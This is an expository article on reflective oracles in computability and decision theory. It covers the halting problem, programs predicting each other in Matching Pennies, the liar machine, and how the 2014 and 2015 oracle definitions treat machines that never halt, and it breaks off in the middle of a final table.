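# Reflective oracles and how they handle machines that never halt

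## Why programs that predict each other loop forever

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device, studied in mathematics and decision theory, that answers questions about what computer programs will output. Unlike older devices of this kind, it also covers programs that consult it, so some of its answers concern its own behaviour. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) used the idea in *Reflective Oracles* to describe rational players who reason about one another, and later authors have applied it to prediction and to learning agents.

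A rational player chooses the best reply to what the other player will do, but the other player's choice depends in turn on what the first player will do. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, illustrate this with a scene from *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley poisoned by guessing what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks about Westley. People usually tire of this kind of reasoning and stop, but two programs may continue it forever.

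### Programs that halt and programs that run on

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step the head reads the symbol beneath it, and the rules determine which symbol it writes there, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. The machine halts when it reaches a final state, and its output is what it has written on the tape.

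Because the table of rules is finite, a programmer can write it out as a string of symbols and give it to another machine as input. A universal machine can take such a description of any machine and simulate it, which means carrying out the described machine's steps one after another.

A machine may never halt. It may repeat the same cycle forever, or it may keep doing new work at every step. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the example of a program that searches for larger and larger twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, and prints a digit for each new pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually print its last digit and then keep searching forever. We can learn that a machine halts by watching it do so, but if it is still running after a century, we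 have learned only that it has not halted yet.

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt on that input. No program can do this in every case, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that some program does decide the halting problem, and call it the decider.
2. Write a new program q that takes the text of a program p as its input. It uses the decider to find out whether p would halt if p received its own text as input.
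3. If the decider's answer is yes, q enters an infinite loop. If the answer is no, q halts at once.
4. Run q on the text of q. By step 3, q halts on this input if and only if it does not halt on this input.

That is a contradiction, so there is no decider. The trick in step 3 goes by the name of diagonalization: one builds a machine that asks what it will do and then does something else. Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's paper of 1936. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not even occur there, since Turing designed his machines to run for ever, although he did prove that closely related problems are undecidable. The self-referential argument appears in a book by Stephen Kleene from 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name in 1958. (They still think a qualified credit to Turing is reasonable.)

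### What an oracle adds

An oracle is a black box that a machine can consult during a computation. The machine writes a question on a special tape and receives the answer in a single step. Theorists study what a machine could do with an oracle and leave unspecified how the box works.

The natural first example is a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts on a given input. A machine with this oracle can therefore decide halting for ordinary programs, which no ordinary machine can do. But it cannot decide halting for machines of its own kind, because the proof above does not depend on what q is made of. Hamkins and Nenu point out that for every notion of computability, including oracle machines, no procedure of a given kind decides halting for all programs of that kind. If a machine with the halting oracle could decide whether machines with the halting oracle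 halt, then q, equipped with the same oracle, could use that machine as its subroutine, and step 4 would apply unchanged.

One could add a stronger oracle that covers machines with the halting oracle, but it would not cover machines that use the stronger oracle itself. Those would need a still stronger one. This hierarchy never ends, and no machine at any level can predict all the machines at its own level.

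### Matching Pennies with open source code

In game theory, players must be able to predict other players as capable as themselves. Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the problem with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins if they differ. Both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing power, and each starts with complete information about the world, including the other's source code.

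Two finite programs can each have access to the other's full code without an endless nesting of descriptions. The technique that makes this possible is also behind Kleene's second recursion theorem, which he proved in 1938. *The Recursion Theorem*, a chapter of an online text on computability, states a version in which for every program p there is a program q* such that running q* on any input r gives the same result as running p on the pair (q*, r). A programmer can therefore write p as if the program's own text were available as an extra input, and the theorem supplies a program for which this is true. Programs that print themselves use the same method. Such a program stores a copy of its instructions as data, and the instructions rebuild the whole text from that data, so the text never has to contain a full copy of itself.

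Suppose each program tries the obvious method of simulating its opponent and choosing the best reply. Program A starts by simulating program B, which starts by simulating A, which starts by simulating B, and so on. Each simulation needs a result from the one inside it, and there is no innermost simulation, so neither program ever outputs heads or tails. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the computation has no last step.

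Perhaps a cleverer method could predict the opponent without running it. In Matching Pennies that would not help either. There are only four pairs of fixed choices:

| First player | Second player | Who would choose differently after a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | The second player, who would switch to tails |
| Heads | Tails | The first player, who would switch to tails |
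| Tails | Tails | The second player, who would switch to heads |
| Tails | Heads | The first player, who would switch to heads |

In every row, one player loses despite predicting the other correctly. A player who chooses the best reply would not lose this way, so no pair of fixed choices is consistent with both players predicting accurately, however they make their predictions.

The endless simulation and the lack of a consistent pair are separate problems. Matching Pennies has no consistent pair of fixed choices, so no method could find one. If the game is changed so that both players win a dollar when the pennies match, heads and heads is a consistent pair. Two programs that simulate each other still never reach it, because neither simulation finishes and produces a choice.

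The economist Ken Binmore described the difficulty earlier, in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he imagines that the players are Turing machines that exchange their code numbers before the game starts. A perfectly rational machine ought then to be able to predict the others, since it has every detail of their design. A universal machine can do this, but he wrote that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is in this sense an unattainable ideal. His point depends on the predictor also being a player, because a player who simulates the opponent may cause the loop. An outside observer who simulates a program gets into a loop only if the program loops by itself.

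Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem either. If only the first player had one, that player could check whether the opponent's program halts, run it if it does, and match its choice. But when both players have the oracle, each faces an opponent that also consults it, and the oracle can only determine whether machines without an oracle halt. The players therefore have the same problem predicting each other as they did without the oracle.

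### How chance removes the contradiction

Classical game theory supplies the missing answer by letting players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability h. The first player then wins with probability h by choosing heads and 1 − h by choosing tails. If h is above 1/2, the first player's best reply is always heads, to which the second player's best reply is always tails, and the cycle of best replies starts again. The same happens in reverse if h is below 1/2. The first player is indifferent between the two actions, and therefore free to randomise, only when h = 1/2. By the same reasoning, the first player must also choose heads with probability 1/2. Each player can then know the other's strategy and still have no reason to change, because the probabilities don't reveal which action the other will take. Such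 a combination of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium, and Matching Pennies has only this one.

This is a good answer to the question of which strategies are consistent, but a less satisfying account of how players come to adopt them. Fallenstein and colleagues object that it treats players as special objects which the theorist has to list by hand. They argue that a player is in reality a physical thing, like a rock or a cloud, and that a decision-maker should be able to treat other players as part of the environment. Wyeth and colleagues object that it is unclear why players who start with beliefs and update them on evidence should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

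A probabilistic Turing machine is a Turing machine that can also flip coins. If such a machine outputs 1 with probability a, outputs 0 with probability b, and has no other possible outputs, then the probability that it never halts is 1 − a − b, which is zero if the machine is certain to halt. For example, a machine that flips a fair coin, outputs 1 on heads and loops forever on tails has a = 1/2 and b = 0, so it never halts with probability 1/2.

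Letting two programs flip coins makes a consistent answer possible, but it does not stop the regress that keeps them from reaching it. In Matching Pennies, a program that ignores its opponent and flips a fair coin plays its equilibrium strategy, but it predicts nothing and would play the same way against an opponent that always chose heads. A program that estimates its opponent's probabilities by simulation and then picks the best reply still runs forever if its opponent does the same.

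### The liar machine

Programs can avoid this loop by querying an oracle instead of simulating each other. A probabilistic oracle machine is a machine M that can flip coins and query an oracle O. The query O(M, p) is "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?", and the oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. M may itself use O. If the oracle always gave the same answer to the same query, a machine could prove it wrong by diagonalization, querying the oracle about its own output and then doing the opposite. Letting the oracle answer some queries at random avoids this problem.

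Suppose a machine is certain to halt and output 0 or 1, and let a be the probability that it outputs 1. The oracle must answer 1 if a is greater than p and 0 if a is less than p. If a equals p, the oracle may choose between 0 and 1 with any probabilities.

The liar machine M queries O(M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer, 1 − O(M, 1/2). Kleene's theorem guarantees that a machine can refer to itself in this way. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The machine outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers 0, so the probability a that it outputs 1 is 1 − x. There are three cases, depending on whether a is greater than, less than or equal to 1/2.

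- Suppose that x is less than 1/2. Then a is greater than 1/2, so the oracle must answer 1 every time. That makes x equal to 1, which is not less than 1/2.
- Suppose that x is greater than 1/2. Then a is less than 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0 every time. That makes x equal to 0, which is not greater than 1/2.
- Suppose that x equals 1/2. Then a equals 1/2 as well, the oracle is free to answer as it likes, and answering 1 half of the time is permitted.

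Only the last case is possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) states that every reflective oracle must answer this query with 1 with probability 1/2. The liar machine then outputs 1 or 0 with equal probability, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

The value 1/2 comes from the threshold in the query. If the machine queries O(M, 1/3) and outputs the opposite of the result, the same three cases show that a must equal 1/3, so the oracle has to return 1 with probability 2/3.

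A machine can't make the oracle wrong by asking a question once and then acting against the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues stipulate that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when the question is the same, so one random answer doesn't help the machine predict the next. The oracle also only compares a, the machine's probability of outputting 1, with a threshold. If it reported a itself, a machine could request its own number and output 0 if the number was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A report above 1/2 would make the true value 0, and any other report would make it 1, so every report would be false. Random answers at the exact threshold obscure the exact value of a that such a machine would need.

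All of this relies on the liar machine always halting, whatever the oracle returns, so that a and b add up to 1. Suppose M instead calls O(M, 1/2) repeatedly until it returns 0, and then outputs 1. If the oracle has any chance of returning 0, M is certain to output 1. Then a = 1, so the oracle must always return 1. But if the oracle always returns 1, M runs forever and outputs nothing. Then a = 0, which is less than 1/2, so the oracle must return 0. No choice of probabilities satisfies the rule, so the rule that works for the liar machine cannot hold for every machine that might run forever. We still need to decide what the oracle should return for a machine that gives no output.

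## The 2014 oracle, which answered only about machines certain to halt

The first definition of a reflective oracle, from 2014, covered only machines that were certain to halt whatever answers the oracle gave them. The oracle answered 0 to every question about any other machine.

### From truth predicates to oracle machines

*Topological truth predicates*, a forum post of 15 November 2014, set out that idea. It was posted by Benya_Fallenstein, the username of Benja Fallenstein, who was first author on *Reflective Oracles*. The post was about perfect Bayesian agents. Such an agent may not know which of many possible worlds it lives in, but it knows everything that happens in each one, so it can calculate how well each of its actions would turn out. This is hard to reconcile with the agent being part of the world. Suppose the world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed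 rules. The agent must work out what the grid will do later from every starting state, although the agent is itself a pattern in the grid. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, can't model an environment that contains another AIXI. Fallenstein argued that the ideal of a perfect Bayesian agent caused this problem, and that AIXI was only one example.

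A truth predicate for a language is a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of that language. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich language can't contain its own truth predicate, since one could then write a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. Benya_Fallenstein proposed a weaker substitute, a function θ that takes two sentences φ and ψ, which may mention θ itself, and returns a number from 0 to 1. The two sentences must not both be true. If φ is true, θ(φ, ψ) is 0. If ψ is true, θ(φ, ψ) is 1. If neither is true, θ(φ, ψ) can be any number in that range.

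The sentences must also satisfy a topological condition: each must be "open". If an open sentence is true for one choice of θ, it is also true for every choice close enough to it, meaning every choice with nearly the same values on some finite list of inputs. A liar-like pair of sentences shows why this matters. Let φ be the sentence "θ(φ, ψ) is greater than 1/2" and let ψ be "θ(φ, ψ) is less than 1/2". If φ were true, θ(φ, ψ) would have to be 0, which is not greater than 1/2. If ψ were true, θ(φ, ψ) would have to be 1, which is not less than 1/2. So the value is exactly 1/2 and both sentences are false, which is consistent because the rule allows any value when both are false. With "at least" in place of "greater than" in φ, one of the two sentences is always true, and no value of θ(φ, ψ) is consistent. But the new φ is not open, because at exactly 1/2 the smallest decrease makes it false,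 so the rule doesn't apply to this pair.

An agent can use θ to choose between two actions by letting φ say that the first has strictly higher expected utility and ψ say that the second does. A device in the agent's world returns "true" with probability θ(φ, ψ). The agent takes the second action if the device returns "true" and otherwise the first. It therefore always takes the better action, and may choose at random if the two are equally good. Both sentences are open as long as the utility function meets a continuity condition, because a strict inequality still holds after a small enough change.

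Christiano replied in a comment that few people would be able to follow the idea in this form, and he suggested a version for computer scientists. He had discussed it with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his version, an oracle takes a probabilistic oracle machine M and a number n, and returns a fraction within 1/n of the interval from a to 1 − b. If M is certain to output 0 or 1, that interval is the single point a, so the oracle approximates a. In his sketch, the oracle could treat a failure to halt arbitrarily.

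The oracle in Christiano's sketch reports a number, but its error margin and random answers prevent a machine from asking for its own probability and then contradicting the report. Suppose a machine requests its own value of a to within 1/10, outputs 0 if the report is above 1/2, and outputs 1 otherwise. The oracle can report 0.45 half of the time and 0.55 the other half. Then a is 1/2, and both reports are within the margin.

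### The definition

Fallenstein simplified the suggestion so that the oracle answers the yes-or-no questions O(M, p) instead of reporting a number. A possible oracle is any rule that assigns each question a probability of receiving the answer 1, even if its answers are all wrong. Fallenstein considered machines that halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1 under every possible oracle. The 2014 term for such a machine was a "query", but we will call it an eligible machine to avoid confusion with the question O(M, p).

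If a machine M is eligible, a reflective oracle O must follow the same rule as for the liar machine. It may answer at random only if p equals a, the probability that M outputs 1 when it uses O itself. If M is not eligible, O answers 0 whatever p is.

The liar machine from the previous section is eligible because it makes one call and then outputs a digit whatever the answer. A machine that flips a coin until it gets heads and then outputs 1 is also eligible. It could get tails forever, but the probability of that is zero.

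The simple rule allowed no consistent answer about the machine M that keeps calling O(M, 1/2) until the oracle returns 0, and then outputs 1. M is not eligible, because it would run forever with an oracle that always answers 1. The actual oracle therefore answers 0 to every question about M. This means it answers no when asked whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, although M gets a 0 on its first call and is certain to output 1. The definition allows this because it requires correct answers only about eligible machines. For any other machine, an answer of 0 carries no information about its output.

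### Where the existence proof uses halting

Fallenstein proved that such an oracle exists by showing that there is a fixed point, an oracle whose answers stay the same when recomputed from the behaviour of machines that use it. The theorem that supplies the fixed point requires that a small change in the oracle never make the correct answer jump from 0 to 1 or back. So if a machine's a is below the threshold p with one oracle, it must also be below p with every oracle close enough to the first.

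Eligible machines meet this condition because they halt. The argument is easiest to follow with numbers.

1. Suppose M is eligible, that a is 0.4 with oracle O, and that the threshold p is 0.5. The gap between them is 0.1, and half of the gap is 0.05.
2. M halts with probability 1, so there is some number of steps within which it halts with probability greater than 0.95. Say that 100 steps are enough.
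3. In 100 steps M can make at most 100 calls to the oracle. There are only finitely many ways for the first 100 steps to go, so there are only finitely many questions that M could ask in that time.
4. Take a second oracle whose probability of answering 1 differs from that of O by less than 0.05/100, or 0.0005, on each of those questions. The chance that the change affects any answer that M receives in its first 100 steps is less than 0.05.
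5. With probability greater than 0.9, then, M halts within 100 steps and gives the same output with either oracle. With the second oracle a is less than 0.4 + 0.1, which is 0.5, and the correct answer is still 0.

Step 2 fails for a machine that may run forever. One example is the earlier machine that repeats one question until it gets the answer 0 and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 to this question with probability exactly 1, the machine never halts and a is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.999999, the machine is certain to get a 0 eventually, and a is 1. An arbitrarily small change in the oracle can therefore change a from 0 to 1. No fixed number of steps captures most of the machine's behaviour for all such oracles, because the closer the probability is to 1, the longer the machine runs on average before it halts.

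This is one reason eligibility refers to every possible oracle. The proof involves finding a fixed point in the space of oracles, and since that point could be anywhere in the space, the proof has to control how machines behave under every oracle.

### The halting test

Because the oracle answers 0 about ineligible machines, a single call can test whether an ordinary probabilistic machine T, which makes no oracle calls, is certain to halt. Let T′ be a machine that runs T and outputs 1 if T halts. If T halts with probability 1, then T′ is eligible and always outputs 1, so the oracle answers 1 to O(T′, 0). Otherwise, T′ is ineligible and the oracle answers 0. Fallenstein included the rule for this purpose, expecting to need it for a version of AIXI that would have to discard models of the world that might never halt.

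The same construction also works for machines that call the oracle, but then it tests whether they are certain to halt under every possible oracle. Diagonalization seems likely to cause trouble here. Suppose a machine D applies the test to itself by building D′, which runs D and outputs 1 if D halts, and then calling O(D′, 0). If the answer is 1, meaning that D passes the test, D loops forever. If the answer is 0, D halts.

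One possible oracle answers 1 to every question. D would loop with that oracle, so neither D nor D′ is eligible. The actual oracle must then answer 0 to O(D′, 0), which makes D halt. D is therefore certain to halt with the actual oracle, even though it failed the test. This is not a contradiction, because the test covers all possible oracles and D would loop with some of them.

The contradiction returns if the test covers only the actual oracle. Suppose the oracle had to answer 1 to O(D′, 0) if D is certain to halt with this oracle, and 0 otherwise. Let x be the probability that it answers 1. If x is zero, D is certain to halt, so the oracle should have answered 1. If x is greater than zero, D loops with probability x, so the oracle should always have answered 0. Random answers do not help, because this rule has no borderline case where the oracle can choose freely. Benya_Fallenstein (2015),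 in *Multibit reflective oracles*, used a machine like D to explain why no oracle can check whether machines with access to that same oracle eventually loop.

The phrase "under every oracle" prevents this by making eligibility a fixed property of the machine's program. D can contradict the answer it receives from the actual oracle, but this doesn't change what it would do with all the other oracles, which determines whether it is eligible.

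Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the contradiction differently in their August 2015 paper. In this version, a machine qualifies if it halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1 when run with the particular oracle being considered, and the rules allow any answer about machines that do not qualify. The oracle cannot always answer 0 about D, because D would then be certain to halt and the correct answer would be 1. But it may answer 1 with any probability greater than zero, because D then has some chance of looping and so does not qualify. The oracle can no longer be used to test whether a machine halts, because its answer about a machine that might loop can be anything.

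### How hard it is to recognise an eligible machine

An ordinary halting oracle is not powerful enough to recognise eligible machines. A commenter in the forum discussion argued that recognising them is exactly as hard as deciding statements of the form "for every m there is an n such that ...", where a program can check the condition for any given m and n. The commenter warned that they had written the mathematics quickly and had not checked it carefully.

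The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes has this form, since it says that for every number m there is a pair of twin primes above m. It can be turned into a question about eligibility using a machine that picks m at random, with every whole number having some chance of being picked. The machine then searches for a pair of twin primes above m and outputs 1 if it finds one. It always halts if there are infinitely many pairs, but if there is a last pair, it may pick an m beyond that pair and search forever. So the machine is eligible exactly if there are infinitely many twin primes, and one call to the 2014 oracle would settle the question. The same method works for any other statement of this form, so recognising eligible machines is at least as hard as deciding such statements.

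The other half of the argument is meant to show that it is no harder. The comment treats the oracle's answers as an infinite string of 0s and 1s on a tape that the machine reads. Suppose that a machine halts with probability 1 for every such tape. Then for any small ε there is a single number of steps T within which it halts with probability greater than 1 − ε, whatever is on the tape. If there were no such T, for every T some tape would keep the machine running beyond T steps with probability at least ε. Infinitely many of these tapes begin with the same bit. Of those, infinitely many also share their second bit, and so on. The shared bits form a single infinite tape on which the machine has probability at least ε of running beyond any number of steps, which contradicts the assumption that it halts with probability 1.

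For given values of ε and T, a program can check whether the machine halts in time, because in T steps the machine reads at most T bits of the tape and T coin flips. Eligibility therefore has the required form, "for every ε there is a T such that ...". A double halting oracle, which solves the halting problem for machines that have an ordinary halting oracle, can decide such statements. A machine with an ordinary halting oracle can determine whether a suitable T exists for any given ε, so it can search smaller and smaller values of ε for one with no suitable T. The statement is true if this search never ends, which the double halting oracle can determine.

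The comment's caution was reasonable, because a machine can be certain to halt when it calls an oracle and still run forever on some tape. For example, a machine that repeats one question until it gets the same answer twice in a row never halts on a tape that alternates between 0 and 1. But the oracle answers each call independently, so the machine is certain to get two equal answers in a row eventually, whatever the oracle's probabilities are, and is therefore eligible.

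The conclusion still holds if one works with the oracles directly. The probability of halting within T steps depends continuously on finitely many of the oracle's probabilities, and for every oracle it rises towards 1 as T grows. Because the space of oracles is compact, Dini's theorem again gives a single T that works for all of them. One then has to check, for given ε and T, whether a certain polynomial stays above 1 − ε when its variables range from 0 to 1, and a known procedure decides this.

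Fallenstein noted later in the discussion that if the oracle no longer had to recognise eligible machines, one could give agents a separate double halting oracle for ordinary machines, and they could do the same things as before.

### The cost for a simplicity prior

The definition was harder to use than it looks. Fallenstein's next step towards an agent like AIXI was a simplicity prior, the starting point of the prediction method called Solomonoff induction. A simplicity prior gives each infinite string of bits the probability that a randomly chosen program would output it, with shorter programs more likely to be chosen. Each program is a hypothesis about where the bits come from. Fallenstein wanted a machine S that generates strings with these probabilities, so that an agent could query the reflective oracle about S and learn, for example, the probability that the string begins with 0111010.

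That query needs a machine that runs S until it has seven bits and outputs 1 if they match. If S might stop producing bits under even one possible oracle, this machine is not eligible, and the actual oracle answers 0 whatever the true probability. So S must keep producing bits forever under every oracle, including oracles that give it false information about which programs are safe to run. Fallenstein needed several workarounds to achieve this.

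**Replacing a run with a binary search.** Suppose Q is a machine that runs a hypothesis H until H produces its first bit, then outputs that bit. If H might loop, Q might never halt. Instead of running Q, S can call O(Q, 1/2) and flip a fair coin. On heads, S takes the oracle's answer as the bit. On tails, S tries another threshold, 3/4 if the answer was 1 and 1/4 if it was 0, and keeps halving the interval this way. Each round has a 1/2 chance of being the last, so the search is certain to end whatever the oracle answers.

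If Q is eligible and the oracle is reflective, the search also produces a 1 with the same probability as Q. Suppose Q outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The first six rounds go as follows.

| Round | Threshold | Oracle's answer | Chance that the search ends in this round | Total probability of output 1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.625 |
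| 4 | 0.6875 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.6875 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | 0 | 1/32 | 0.6875 |
| 6 | 0.703125 | 0 | 1/64 | 0.6875 |

The answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 are the first binary digits of 0.7, and the last column approaches 0.7 as the rounds continue. If a threshold equals the true probability, the oracle may answer at random, but both answers lead to the same total. For example, if the true probability is 0.625, an answer of 1 in the third round adds 1/8, and every later answer is 0. An answer of 0 adds nothing, but every later answer is 1, which adds 1/16, 1/32 and so on, for a total of 1/8.

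The second bit must have the right probability given the first. If the first bit was 1, Fallenstein's method was to apply the binary search to a machine that runs H, restarts if the first bit is 0, and outputs the second bit if the first is 1. But this machine may not be eligible even if H always produces an infinite string. For example, H might call the oracle about the liar machine, output the answer as its first bit, and then output only 1s. With a reflective oracle, the first bit is 1 half of the time. With an oracle that always answers 0, the first bit is never 1, so the restarting machine never halts. That makes it ineligible, so the reflective oracle answers 0 to every question about it, and the search produces a second bit of 0 where H would have produced 1.

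A machine that never restarts avoids this. To test whether the second bit is 1 with probability greater than r, given that the first was 1, the machine runs H for two bits. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − r/2 if the bits are 11, with probability (1 − r)/2 if they are 10, and with probability 1/2 if the first bit is 0. Its total probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 exactly when that conditional probability is above r. The binary search can then vary r and keep the oracle's threshold at 1/2.

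With these searches S can produce an infinite string from any program, but if the program might stop producing bits, the string need not have anything to do with what the program does. S must therefore check whether a hypothesis H produces an infinite string with probability 1 under every oracle. Fallenstein adapted the halting test for this. A test machine picks a number n at random, with no upper limit, runs H until it has produced n bits, and then outputs 1. If H halts before that, the test machine enters an infinite loop. If H might stop after, say, 40 bits under some oracle, then n might be greater than 40, and the test machine might run forever. So the test machine is eligible exactly if H is a valid hypothesis, and S can check this with one call to the oracle with threshold 0.

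Fallenstein dealt with invalid hypotheses by having S pick only one program. If the program fails the test, S outputs an endless stream of zeros. If it passes, S outputs a 1 and then generates the hypothesis's bits by binary search. If S instead kept picking programs until one passed, an oracle that always answers 0 would make it search forever without producing a bit.

All strings from valid hypotheses now begin with an extra 1, and the agent can recover the intended prior by looking only at those. Suppose the oracle's answers show that S begins with 1 with probability 0.2 and with 10111010 with probability 0.002. Given that the first bit is 1, the remaining string begins with 0111010 with probability 0.002/0.2 = 0.01. Fallenstein regarded this last step as a kludge and suspected there was a more elegant way.

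Christiano had meanwhile questioned whether machines needed to halt under every oracle. By 25 January 2015, Benya_Fallenstein had a new version, based on that discussion, in which S can pick a program and run it, whether or not the program ever stops producing bits.

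## The 2015 oracle, which fills in an answer for machines that never halt

Christiano objected to the halting requirement because he remembered the results holding without it, as long as the oracle could treat a machine's non-halting probability arbitrarily. The oracle that Fallenstein defined in January 2015 therefore acts as if every machine produced an output, filling one in for the runs that never end.

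### Brouwer's theorem or Kakutani's

Christiano analyzes a machine one step at a time. Suppose a machine is about to call the oracle, which will answer 1 with probability 0.4. The machine goes on to output 1 with probability 0.9 if the answer is 1, and with probability 0.2 if the answer is 0. Its total probability of outputting 1 is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. A small change in any of these three probabilities changes the total only slightly, even if the machine sometimes runs forever. Christiano proposed to recompute the whole oracle by this rule and then apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from a compact, convex space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

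The one drawback he saw was that an agent like AIXI could no longer discard models of the world that might not halt, so it would need some other restriction, such as a limit on how much computation the world performs. Fallenstein was not worried, because a separate double halting oracle would make up for it.

But Fallenstein did not think Brouwer's theorem was enough. In Christiano's sketch, which had no thresholds, the oracle answers 1 about a machine with the same probability as the machine outputs 1, and this probability changes smoothly. When a question has a threshold, the correct answer can change abruptly. Let N be a machine that asks the oracle one question about some other machine and outputs the answer. If the oracle answers 1 to that question with probability 0.499, so does N, and the correct answer to O(N, 1/2) is 0. If the probability is 0.501, the correct answer is 1. A function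 that returns a single value has to jump somewhere between these two cases, and Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous function.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to functions that return a set of values. At exactly 0.5, such a function can return every probability from 0 to 1, which fills the gap between the two answers. Fallenstein's rule of thumb was that proofs about agents who must choose exactly the best action generally need Kakutani's theorem, because the best action changes abruptly where two actions are equally good. Brouwer's theorem is enough if the agents may fall slightly short of the best.

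The step-by-step method also needs the probability that a machine will output 1 from its next state, which the oracle's yes-or-no answers about thresholds don't directly give. Fallenstein recovered this probability with the binary search from the simplicity prior. Each round of the search is less likely to take place than the one before, so a small change in the oracle's answers still changes the result only slightly.

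In the same reply, Fallenstein suggested that it might be more elegant to ask about the first bit a machine outputs, which may be 1, 0 or nothing, and not mention halting at all. A machine that halts without outputting anything then counts the same as one that loops.

### Acting as if every machine wrote forever

In *Multibit reflective oracles*, Benya_Fallenstein applied this to machines that can output any number of bits. Such a machine writes on a tape that only moves forward, so it can't erase anything. It may write forever or stop after a finite number of bits. A question to the oracle now contains a string x as well as a machine M and a threshold p. The question is whether the output of M begins with x with probability greater than p.

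The oracle has two parts. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. The second assigns every machine a probability distribution over infinite strings, and the oracle answers as if the machine's output came from that distribution. The oracle may answer at random only if p is exactly the probability the distribution gives to strings beginning with x. The distribution must give each finite string at least the probability that the machine actually writes it.

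Suppose M writes 01 and then loops. The distribution must give probability 1 to strings that begin with 01. M never writes a third bit, but every infinite string has one, so the probabilities of 010 and 011 must add up to 1. Any split is allowed, such as 0.25 and 0.75. Now suppose that after writing 01, M flips a fair coin, writes a 1 on heads and loops on tails. M writes 011 with probability 1/2, so the distribution must give at least 1/2 to 011 and at most 1/2 to 010. The oracle is free only in how it assigns the probability of the runs in which M stops writing.

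jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, a summary of the work up to March of that year, described the new oracle as behaving somewhat arbitrarily about machines that might not halt, to an extent that depends on how likely they are not to halt.

The later papers returned to questions about a single bit. Benya_Fallenstein had already reported that an oracle for single bits could do everything a multibit oracle could, although the construction, by a colleague, Marcello, needed three tricks. Fallenstein's follow-up post, *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* (2015), gave a simpler method. It represents each hypothesis as a machine that takes the earlier bits as input and outputs only the next one. To find the probability of 011, one uses the oracle to find the probability of a first bit of 0, then of a 1 after 0, and then of a 1 after 01. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the probability of 011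 is their product, 0.1. In this version a question also includes the machine's input, which we will omit when there is none.

### The two rules

The oracle must be able to answer at random, which prevents contradictions about machines that halt, and to fill in an answer for machines that never halt. The second ability cannot replace the first. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, a July 2015 talk (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015), describes a simpler oracle that fails because it never answers at random. This oracle returns a program's output if there is one, and may return either 0 or 1 if the program loops forever. A program can ask the oracle about itself and output the opposite. That program always halts, so the freedom to answer arbitrarily about loops doesn't help, and the oracle is wrong whatever it returns.

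The talk then gave two rules for an oracle with both kinds of freedom. As before, a is the probability that M outputs 1 when it uses O, and b is the probability that it outputs 0.

- If a is greater than p, O answers 1 to O(M, p).
- If b is greater than 1 − p, O answers 0 to O(M, p).

If neither condition holds, the oracle may give any answer, including a random one. The condition in the second rule is the same as 1 − b < p, where 1 − b is the probability that M would output 1 if every run that never halts counted as an output of 1. So the oracle has to answer no only if even this probability is below p. The two rules can't conflict, because a > p and b > 1 − p would make a + b greater than 1.

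If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, then b = 1 − a, so under the second rule O answers 0 if a < p, as it did for the liar machine. The rule changes only for machines that might not halt, where a < p becomes the stricter condition 1 − b < p.

Fallenstein and colleagues considered only halting machines in the main text of their August 2015 paper. Their results there concern agents that call the oracle once and then act, and such agents always halt. They introduce the change to the second rule in the conclusion and prove in Appendix B that an oracle satisfying both rules exists.

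The proof gives slightly more than the two rules, because it supplies a single filled-in value q for each machine, with a ≤ q ≤ 1 − b. The oracle answers 1 if p is below q and 0 if p is above q, and it may answer at random only if p equals q. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses this property as the definition of a reflective oracle. Other papers have required only the two rules, which allow random answers for any p between a and 1 − b.

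### A machine that halts half of the time

Suppose M picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. It outputs 1 if the number is 1, 2 or 3, outputs 0 if the number is 4 or 5, and otherwise loops forever. Then M outputs 1 with probability a = 0.3, outputs 0 with probability b = 0.2, and never halts with probability 0.5.

The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.3. It must answer 0 if p is above 0.8, because b is then greater than 1 − p. The filled-in value q can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose it is 0.5.

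| Threshold p | What the two rules require | Answer with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, because a = 0.3 is greater than 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | Nothing | 1 |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0 or 1, possibly at random |
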